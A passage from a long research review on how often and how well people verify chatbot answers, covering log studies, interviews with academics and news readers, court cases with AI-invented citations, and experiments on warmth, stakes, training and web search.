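Searches made elsewhere are probably the largest gap in these records. Shi and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from a search engine within 30 minutes before or after. If people searched to check ChatGPT's answer in one in ten of those sessions, that would be about 8% of all sessions, more than the 5.4% with a referral. But people search often while they are at a computer, and a search made before the session can't be a check on it. Without the prompts and search terms, researchers can't tell a check from an unrelated search.

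Comscore's records cover only desktop computers, so they also miss the check when someone asks ChatGPT on a laptop and looks up the answer on a phone. A parent who asks about a dose of paracetamol and then reads the leaflet would appear in Comscore's records as a session without a referral. In Biswas and Lin's data, the same parent would count as accepting the answer if the conversation continued, and would not appear if it ended there.

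The records also can't show how many errors users caught, because none of the four studies established whether the answers people accepted were correct. Better tracking of clicks would not solve this problem.

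## Interviews, observed sessions and failures on record

Logs show that people seldom open the sources behind a chatbot's answer. To find out why, researchers have watched people use chatbots and asked them to explain what they were doing. These studies had only 12 to 53 participants each, so they are a poor guide to how common a habit is. They are more useful for learning what people were thinking when they didn't check an answer, and what went wrong when they did.

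### Sixteen academics at work

Academics should be among the most careful users of chatbots, since judging sources is part of their job. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) of City St George's, University of London, observed 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers in fields from law to games studies. Participants chose tasks they already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding papers on a topic or summarising one. They worked for 30 minutes while sharing their screens and thinking aloud, then answered questions. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The researchers revealed that they were studying verification only after the work was over.

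They identified seven factors that influenced whether participants checked an answer:

| Factor | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|
| Type of task | People searching for literature checked sources closely, while two of those looking for ideas didn't check the sources at all |
| Importance of checking | People were stricter about material for their own papers than about side tasks |
| Cost and benefit | One person let a wrong model name in a summary pass, but checked a point about the data they needed |
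| How accurate the answer seemed | Clashes with prior knowledge and bold claims without references raised doubts, while neatly formatted references reassured some people |
| Trust in the chatbot | Invented references in the past made people suspicious, while good experiences made them check less |
| Apparent relevance | Answers that began by restating the question seemed to address it even when the rest did not |
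| Consistency of the conversation | When answers didn't fit together, people reread the chat to find out whether they or the chatbot had made the mistake |

All 16 participants used their existing knowledge to judge answers, which helped least on subjects that were new to them. When they knew a paper, they checked parts of its summary, but they often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. One participant came across an unfamiliar term and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". But the same person was more cautious at another point because the subject was new, so unfamiliarity doesn't always lead people to accept an answer.

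Nine participants said they didn't trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. Trust could also grow quickly within a session. One participant doubted a quotation, looked for it in the original paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. They decided the quotation was correct and didn't check the next two. This behavior is consistent with automation bias, since one successful check is little evidence that the next quotation is correct.

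Six participants put off checking information until they needed it for a paper, thesis or other output. This can save time, because much of what people read early in a project never reaches the final version. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, and an unchecked claim can influence what someone looks for in the meantime. The sessions were too short to show whether participants did the later checks they described.

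### Checks that failed

Participants often combined several methods of checking, and most methods failed at least once. The simplest was to ask the chatbot for its sources. One participant working in a new research area did this three times. The chatbot made up academic-style references and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

Opening the links didn't always help. Two participants reached a missing page or the wrong one. Others searched a source for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the point. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Someone who stopped after the first search might have concluded that the chatbot had made the idea up.

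Checks can also lead people to reject good information. One participant used a version of ChatGPT connected to Consensus, a search engine for academic papers. ChatGPT described one paper as a study, but Consensus wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The participant distrusted ChatGPT and believed the label. They didn't want systematic reviews, so they discarded the paper.

The same participant had asked for papers on storytelling in design projects about health. The first answer mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, but the papers it suggested were not about storytelling. The participant first suspected their own wording and had to reread the conversation to see that the chatbot's suggestions had been off topic from the start. Checking that the papers existed would not have revealed this.

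A participant who wanted to understand a formula asked ChatGPT for a worked example, then recalculated the values in a programming tool. This check, one of the better ones, used neither the chatbot nor its sources, but few factual claims can be tested so directly.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see most of the quick decisions not to check, because participants didn't mention them. The seven factors therefore describe the decisions people were aware of making. The researchers also chose tasks that gave participants something to verify, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. Academics working alone could well check less than these sessions suggest.

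### Links as reassurance

People with less training in judging sources often treated a link as proof that an answer was right. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), is based on interviews in October 2025 with 27 people in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. In hour-long video calls, participants demonstrated how they used chatbots and went through some of their past chats.

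Participants typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites they led to. If they respected the sites, they believed the answer, usually without opening a page. One American's reason for not checking was that "you can always double check if you want to".

Researchers at Northwestern University heard much the same from 20 people who used AI to find news. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that participants looked for names such as CNN or the New York Times among the citations. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI told them.

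That reasoning works only if the answer matches what CNN reported. CNTI's participants mostly assumed it would, partly because they imagined the chatbot reading and understanding its sources as a person would. But Amani and colleagues found that the link next to a claim supported it less than half the time.

In other settings, readers can reasonably take confidence from a link they haven't opened. Encyclopedia readers, for example, can expect that someone else has followed the footnotes and that editors have corrected some of the mistakes. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if that person doesn't open the link, probably nobody will.

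### Hovering and clicking on references

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) measured how often people used references when their task was to judge an answer. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in versions from around July 2025. The questions covered sport, politics, geography, science and literature. They included why leaves change colour in autumn across different species and regions, and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more to fight climate change.

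The researchers told the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but gave no instructions about references. They recorded how often students hovered over a reference or clicked on one. Both rates were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most chatbots.

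The paper's main text doesn't specify whether these are percentages of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. If students clicked on 12% of those, they opened about one page per answer, which would be fairly diligent. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened none in about seven of every eight answers. Ouyang and Narechania's conclusion that people rarely use references fits the second reading better.

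Only seven of the nine chatbots showed a preview when users hovered over a reference, so hovering was less useful on the other two. The recordings also would not show a student judging an answer from memory, which is plausible for a question about autumn leaves.

Ouyang and Narechania describe the high satisfaction as a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without validating them. They had separately scored the quality of 1,517 references, and students remained satisfied even with chatbots whose references scored poorly, such as Qwen, though this doesn't show that the students believed anything false. Still, most of the time they didn't open the references, the most obvious evidence, even though they, unlike ordinary users, had been asked to assess accuracy.

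### Surprise and high stakes

When CNTI's participants checked an answer, the usual reason was that it contradicted what they expected or that a mistake could have serious consequences. One American who wanted to know their rights when immigration agents were active in the area switched between ChatGPT, Gemini and pages from law firms. Some participants in India asked chatbots about visa requirements, then confirmed the steps on official websites.

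Surprise helps users catch outdated answers only if they already know something about the subject. One participant received last year's schedule for a college football league, another noticed that all the linked articles dated from early 2024, and a third saw that the articles on a fast-moving story were a month old. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that all three noticed because they already knew the subject well. Someone new to the league would have had no reason to doubt the old schedule.

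Relying on surprise to spot errors can also leave mistaken beliefs uncorrected. One participant checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. Someone who does this will question a correct answer that contradicts a false belief and accept a wrong answer that agrees with it.

Participants did not always check answers, even when the stakes were high. Two participants in India asked chatbots for financial forecasts, including Bitcoin price trends, and immediately traded on them. A third had lost money by following a chatbot's advice and had become very sceptical, but still asked for predictions about shares. No source can confirm a forecast in advance, so the usual checks were of little use.

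These interviews give some support to each theory about who checks chatbots' answers. People were more careful about visas and legal rights, as the theory of epistemic vigilance predicts. But encountering errors changed their habits less than one might expect. Well over half the participants said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, but few could describe an example and nobody had stopped using chatbots because of it.

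### Comparing one chatbot with another

According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interview participants seemed to check a chatbot's answer most often by asking a second chatbot. They also turned to search engines, social media and people they trusted, but only a few followed links to see whether the pages matched the answer.

This seems to conflict with the YouGov survey by Warren and colleagues, in which comparing chatbots was one of the least common checks. The difference may be due to who took part. CNTI's 53 interviewees named an average of nearly three chatbots that they used regularly, and some moved between several to get more free use, so asking another one took little effort. CNTI's *About This Study* says its methods show the range of people's experiences but not how frequent they are, so the survey is better evidence of how common comparing chatbots is.

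A second chatbot is a weak check when both make the same mistake. Some participants told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources. This gives the user some say over which sources count, but the chatbot still selects the ones that qualify. Others tested a chatbot with questions they could already answer. That may expose a very unreliable chatbot, but it reveals little about the chatbot's accuracy on subjects the user doesn't know.

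A better method was to ask a chatbot to recommend good sources and then read them directly. The user still depends on the chatbot's selection, but can compare the original claims.

### Are users the final judges?

Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that participants used chatbots to support their own judgement and saw themselves as "the final arbiters of truth". If this self-image were accurate, they would have kept editorial control. The report describes four participants in enough detail to compare it with what they did.

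One person in India came close to it. While following the war in Gaza, they asked ChatGPT a broad question and then narrower ones about hostages and a statement by Hamas. They usually opened a link to an established news outlet, read the whole article and compared it with ChatGPT's summary. They noticed when the summary left something out, and corrected ChatGPT when it was wrong. ChatGPT suggested the articles, but they also read newspapers, and typically read 10 to 12 articles on a complex subject.

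Another participant in India, who worked in law, asked for lists such as the ten most important international news stories, then chose a few and asked for longer summaries. They decided what to read about, but only from the chatbot's list, so they could not have noticed an important story it left out. They were stricter at work, where they had started to check legal information in books and on Google after finding that a chatbot had made up facts about court cases.

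The third participant, an American, asked Gemini for local headlines and considered it more factual than many news sources. They found it reassuring that they could look up its answers, but almost never did. They also wanted an app that gave strong Republican and Democratic views so that "I could make my own decision". They may well have made their own decisions, but they based them largely on claims they hadn't checked.

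The fourth participant, also American, called chatbots an "80/20 source" that provided 80% of the information for 20% of the effort, and warned against relying too heavily on that 80%. During the interview, they wanted to read a paywalled news story, looked for another article on the same subject, and ended up getting the information from an AI summary.

All four participants chose what to ask about, and three described some form of caution or checking. Only the first regularly compared the chatbot's claims with its sources. Elsewhere, the report states that none of the 53 participants verified information systematically. This seems inconsistent with its description of the first participant, unless "systematically" means checking every answer.

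Conversing with a chatbot may make people feel more in control than they are. Participants were patient with a chatbot's mistakes, pointing them out and asking for another answer. According to CJR, people in both studies liked being able to ask follow-up questions and challenge ideas. A challenge can expose an error if the user knows something the chatbot got wrong. Otherwise, the user gets agreement or a new answer without seeing any new evidence.

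### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers have a duty to check what they submit to a court, and judges enforce it whether or not the lawyer used AI. The first well-known failure was in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated decisions in *Mata*.

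According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Conscious avoidance means suspecting something and deliberately not finding out whether it is true. This is very different from deciding that an answer is safe enough to leave unchecked.

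A fake decision from the case also briefly entered the databases lawyers use to check citations. Castel had attached a copy of the decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported the full text of *Varghese* and added links to the other fake decisions it cited. They removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer who searched for the case might have found it there.

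In other cases, nobody did the review that would have caught the error. In *Garner v. Kadince*, decided in Utah in May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to find cases. Charlotin records that neither of the lawyers responsible read the petition before it was filed. They said they hadn't known that anyone had used AI, and the firm had no policy on it. They therefore couldn't weigh the risk of an AI error, but they had to read the petition regardless.

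A British prosecutor made a similar mistake after an ordinary web search. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, had cited an invented case in the High Court. According to an extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during the search. If so, a lawyer can rely on AI without opening a chatbot. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation for relying on the case "unsatisfactory".

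Products made for lawyers don't remove the risk. Vaquill describes *Farris*, an April 2026 federal appeal in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by Westlaw. Buying a specialist tool may reassure a lawyer, just as a respected name in a list of links reassures a news reader.

Even after someone exposes an error, the correction can be too narrow. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake decisions but kept the legal claims those decisions were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false claims in place. A claim may be harder to question once its invented source is removed, because readers have no source to look up.

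### Journalists and their sources

Journalists also have a professional duty to check, but the evidence on them is more mixed. *Breaking News* (2024) matched some conversations in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT transcripts, to articles published by two news agencies. Journalists had given the chatbot material such as confidential correspondence or other agencies' articles and asked it to write news stories.

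The published articles stayed close to the chatbot's text. Their median ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of one text's wording appears in the same order in another, was 0.62, where 1 would be an exact match. The chatbot therefore strongly influenced which information the articles included and how it was worded. The light editing doesn't prove that nobody checked the facts, because an accurate draft needs few changes.

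Reporters at the New York Times were more careful with a tool built to search the files on Jeffrey Epstein. According to *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), they were sceptical of its answers, and citations gave them "something concrete to inspect and trust". Their training and the seriousness of the subject probably encouraged this caution. The account comes from people at the newspaper and gives an overall impression, not a count of the citations reporters opened. It still suggests that links can prompt people to check answers when their workplace expects it.

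### What counts of court cases can show

Counts of court cases involving invented material have risen quickly:

| Date | Source | Area | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Charlotin's database | Worldwide | about 712 |
| Early June 2026 | Charlotin's database | United States | 1,058 |
| Early June 2026 | Lexis | United States | 889 |
| Early June 2026 | Westlaw | United States | 797 |
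| 10 October 2026 | Charlotin's database | Worldwide | 2,184 |
| 10 October 2026 | Charlotin's database | United States | 1,492 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the June figures from UNC Law Library and the October figures from Vaquill. According to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the worldwide count was still above 2,000 by mid-November, and most of the cases involved people representing themselves. Many of these people had no professional training in checking legal sources.

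By October, lawyers were involved in 587 of the American cases. Vaquill counted 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. The number could have risen this much without lawyers becoming more careless if they filed about 26 times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 as in 2024. Judges and opposing lawyers also know to look for fake citations now, so they may catch more of them.

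Researchers can't turn the count into a rate because nobody knows how many documents lawyers have prepared with AI. The 587 recorded failures would be about 0.6% of 100,000 such documents, but only about 0.006% of ten million.

The true number of failures could also be much higher than the recorded number. For a failure to be counted, someone has to notice it and a court has to write about it. If the parties settle first, there may be no decision to record. *Handling Hallucinations* calls it "somewhat chilling" that the databases include only people who got caught.

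Some counts of AI failures include cases that don't belong in them. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief but did not establish their source, and the lawyer denied using AI to write that part. The company Axis Intelligence's tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). Broad definitions can also mislead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, which is a serious failure but not an invented citation.

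Courts are also unusually good at exposing invented sources, because each side has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's argument and anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. Showing that a real case doesn't support a claim takes longer, so court records probably overrepresent invented sources compared with subtler errors. Few readers of a business report or a health leaflet have an opponent's motive to check every reference, so similar failures there could easily go unnoticed.

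The court cases show that a professional duty and the threat of punishment are not enough to make every lawyer check citations. To learn how often lawyers fail to check, researchers would have to take a random sample of AI-assisted filings, including ones nobody had challenged, and look up every citation.

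## Experiments on what leads people to check

Court records and chat logs don't reveal errors that nobody noticed. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they know and making the chatbot answer some of them wrongly. Participants can often search the web, and software may record which pages they open. To test whether something like the chatbot's tone or a payment for right answers affects checking, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the experiment. They can't randomly assign trust or knowledge, so they usually measure these with questionnaires. People who differ in trust may also differ in other ways that affect whether they check.

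### Who checked in *The Decision to Verify*

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded participants' checking in unusual detail. The 199 participants, recruited online, answered six multiple-choice questions. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many sources name Asian elephants.

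A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed an answer with links beside each question, whether or not the participant wanted help. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Half of the design varied the chatbot's warmth. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got one that gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

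Participants could click a button to open Google's results for the question, and could also use any other site or chatbot. Yazan and colleagues had them install a browser extension that recorded the address of each page they visited, rather than asking them whether they had looked elsewhere. The extension did not record what participants did on each page, and they could delete entries.

Participants visited at least one website that wasn't an AI tool for about 55% of the answers, but most people did so either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for some. If every participant had been 55% likely to check each answer, only about seven would have checked all six or none.

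Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether people checked it elsewhere, so those who checked only some answers showed no sign of picking out the incorrect ones.

The experiment may exaggerate the importance of habit. All six questions were trivia with the same small payment, so participants had little reason to check one more carefully than another. The same people might well check an answer about a child's medicine more carefully than one about a sponge cake. When asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions, about twice the number who visited ordinary websites for only some questions. Some of the 115 may have varied their use of other AI tools rather than websites.

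Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking among the traits the researchers measured. People who scored about one point higher on a seven-point trust scale had roughly one-fifteenth the odds of visiting an ordinary website. More trusting people were also less likely to consult another AI tool, but more likely to message the chatbot that had given them the answer. The statistical model's estimates imply that trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between people in whether they visited ordinary websites.

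It is also unclear how far trust caused people to skip checks. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when people who had looked up the answers had good reason to report less of it. One participant complained that chatbots "were mostly wrong", perhaps judging by the answers they had just seen.

The study measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how well they knew seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". People who knew the terms better did not check more, but they were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. People who scored about one point higher on the five-point scale had 50% higher odds of doing so. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people were better at judging what they found. The result may also partly reflect education, which the analysis did not control for.

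### A warm or chatty chatbot

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking in the same experiment. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of choosing its answer if it was warm. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people slightly more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, although Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as a danger specific to wrong answers. With right and wrong answers combined, warmth had no statistically significant effect on agreement and no clear effect on accuracy.

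The two chatbots may have been too similar for a strong test. Participants rated the warm one 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the one meant to be neutral 4.78.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a clearer effect on belief. They told 477 people that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The chatbot's style was more conversational for some participants than for others, and participants found the false claims more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to think of a conversational chatbot as a machine that lacks human judgement.

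The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. One group had no way to check it, another saw only a small warning icon, a third had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who used the button, and the icon alone made no difference.

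If the four groups were equal in size, about 120 people had the optional button, so the true share for similar people could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Those who chose to click may also have been more sceptical already, so the group that had to click gives better evidence that checking itself lowers belief. The more informative result from the optional group is that about half skipped a one-click check on a health question, though they had picked the question from a list and may not have cared about the answer.

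### Money, feedback and time pressure

People often say they check more when a mistake would matter, but experiments on stakes support this only in part.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could request advice from an AI system that was almost always wrong, and they could decline to answer. Some earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

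With money at stake, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without it. In another experiment, which displayed the payment rule with every question, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53. The share of right answers rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second. Money made people somewhat more careful, but on average they still asked for the bad advice on at least three quarters of the questions. When the advice appeared automatically in a further experiment, payment raised right answers from 7% to 14%, so it also made people more willing to reject advice they had already seen. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

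Combining money with feedback produced a larger change. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles that tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer. They told online participants not to use outside help, so the way to check the chatbot's answer to a puzzle was to solve it themselves. In one experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

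Among participants who consulted the chatbot, those with payment and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot in general. But Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may account for much of the improvement, because it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. Some everyday tasks also provide this feedback, as when a cake doesn't rise, but someone who accepts a wrong date may never learn of the mistake.

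Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure, which should increase reliance on the chatbot, according to research on automation bias. They gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. The limit did make the task harder, since accuracy without a chatbot fell from 47% to 33%. People may have checked so little even without the limit that time pressure could hardly reduce checking further.

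In Johnson (2026), *Raising the Stakes*, higher stakes made overreliance worse. The 52 participants diagnosed a bone disease from pictures of invented creatures, with help from an image-recognition system. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and offered a £4.50 bonus for accuracy. The other group heard that it was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but accepted more of the system's wrong diagnoses.

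One possible reason is that participants had no independent source to consult. More time let them look longer at a picture they weren't sure how to read, and Johnson suggests that pressure may then have led them to defer to the AI. The evidence is limited because the groups were small. They also rated the task's importance almost identically, so the life-threatening disease may not have felt more serious than the mild one.

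These results fit the idea that stakes help most when people have a good way to find the right answer. People can solve a puzzle or read the leaflet in a box of paracetamol, but they can't look up next month's Bitcoin price. Very small rewards may do little even when people can check. In pilot tests for *ChatBench* (2025), a small bonus for right answers made conversations with a chatbot slightly longer but hardly changed the results.

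### Prior knowledge and training

*The Decision to Verify* found that participants who felt more familiar with a topic were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer, and were more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Someone who vaguely remembers reading about elephants and mirrors may take the wrong answer as confirmation. But familiarity averaged only about 2 out of 7, so the study mostly compared people who knew almost nothing with people who knew slightly more. Its result doesn't contradict the finding that academics use detailed knowledge of a paper to check a chatbot's summary of it.

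General reasoning ability seems more useful when people can work out the answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test followed the chatbot's wrong advice less often, while those who trusted AI more followed it more often. People who liked effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but once they had asked it, there was no clear difference in whether they accepted its wrong answers.

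Training may help people manage a conversation with a chatbot even if they never open another source. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, how to word a question and how to judge the reply. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed to answer.

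Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better. The workshop pupils showed more control over what to ask, but the difference may not all be due to the workshop, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test.

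The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts in outside sources, and the researchers did not measure whether pupils did so. They also did not test whether the benefits lasted beyond two days. Clerc and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which training did not reduce overreliance. The two results are compatible, since someone can learn to ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer that sounds complete.

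Pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. This is a wider problem for the field. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that most evaluations of AI training for teachers depend on self-reports, knowledge tests or interviews. A course could improve teachers' results on all three without changing what they do.

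### Whether people's checks find the right answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, opening more ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Part of the reason is that Yazan and colleagues looked for subjects on which web pages disagree, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. Participants who searched could easily find a page that confirmed the error.

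One of the study's answers is also disputable. The study counts 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and 2000 as wrong. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that sources disagreed more on this question than on any other, because Estonia created a legal basis for internet access in 2000. Some participants who were marked wrong may therefore have read good sources carefully.

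People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI pages than was usual for them. The higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between people rather than from consulting more tools, so it only weakly supports Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people use a second AI tool to check the first.

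A small experiment shows how a search can lead people to accept an error. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, showed 15 young adults ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two of the answers were wrong. Participants first judged the answers from their own knowledge, then again with ten Google results beside each one.

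| | Own knowledge | With Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers not accepted, out of 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

The search results made people more accurate, raising the share of correct judgements from about 69% to 74%, because nearly all of the chatbot's answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had accepted and rejected them at the same rates, accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 52%.

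Only three of the 15 apparent catches in the first round were outright rejections. The other 12 were "I'm not sure" responses, which Huang and Hong counted as not accepting the answer. After seeing the search results, many people who had been unsure accepted the wrong answer. For example, ChatGPT had wrongly agreed that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results linked tremor to Parkinson's disease but did not clearly explain the difference. Three people rejected the answer after seeing the results, while nobody had rejected it before.

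Participants who clicked more links caught more errors. This is only weak evidence that reading the pages works better than scanning the list of links, because the study had just 15 participants and two wrong answers. More careful people may also click more links and judge answers better for other reasons.

Larger studies have found mixed effects of searching on accuracy. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the chatbot were still less accurate overall than those without it. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

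The value of a check therefore depends heavily on what the search returns. A leaflet gives a clear dose, but a search for a false story may lead to other sites that repeat it. People may also overestimate how independent a search is. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews about Microsoft's Copilot in which participants most often pictured the chatbot as a search engine that summarised its results. Many then checked its answers with the same search engines they believed it was using. If a misleading page ranks highly, the chatbot and the person checking it may both rely on it.

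### What carries over to ordinary use

The rates of checking in these experiments are a poor guide to how often people check in everyday life. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* had a search button beside every answer and knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they visited. Most people who began the survey dropped out after learning about the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Liao and Sundar's participants only had to click a button, which is much easier than finding and reading a source.

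Participants rarely checked answers by following the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that Yazan and colleagues recorded. With an average of 1.7 such pages per answer, participants clicked about two of the chatbot's links for every 100 answers, even though they visited an outside site for 55 of those answers. Counting only those clicks, as the ChatGPT referral records do, would have missed nearly all of this checking. The search button probably drew people away from the links, so the gap is likely to be smaller in ordinary use, but the result shows that people can check often while rarely clicking the chatbot's links.

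Errors were also far more common in some of these experiments than in most everyday use. Yazan and colleagues wrote five of their six questions themselves because current chatbots could answer most of the questions that older ones had failed to answer. Participants looked elsewhere no more often as the six questions went on, so they showed no sign of growing more suspicious, but they received no feedback on how often the chatbot was wrong.

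Ordinary users choose their own questions, which gives them some advantages over participants in experiments. They know why they want the answer, may know the subject well, and will often have to live with the result. A parent is likely to care more about a child's dose than about losing ten cents on a film question. But users can build a mistaken belief into a question, as NewsGuard did when it asked Claude which river Ukrainians were dying in. Experimenters usually avoid this source of error by writing neutral questions.

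The large differences between people are the result most likely to hold outside the laboratory. They fit Biswas and Lin's finding that challenges to chatbots cluster in certain conversations, although that finding is about conversations rather than people. The importance of the question probably matters more in ordinary use than it did in a quiz where every answer was worth ten pence. The effects of warmth and small payments are harder to generalize, because they depend on how a particular chatbot talks and on the consequences of a particular mistake.

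## Experiments on how a chatbot's answer shapes conclusions

Someone can read other material after a chatbot's answer and still believe roughly what the answer said. To find out how often this happens, researchers control what people read first or which tool they use, then compare their conclusions. Most of these experiments test the last of the four decisions in editorial control, which is what to conclude or pass on. A few also test what people ask, which sources they give weight to, or which claims they accept.

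### Reading the summary before the reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. The researchers reworded Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews to create a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product. Participants started with the seller's description. Some then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while others read the reviews first. After each stage they rated the product on a five-point scale and said how likely they were to buy it.

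The summary moved people's ratings much further when it came before the reviews. The table shows how far attitudes shifted, on average, towards the summary's view, in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Favourable | 0.3 | 0.2 |

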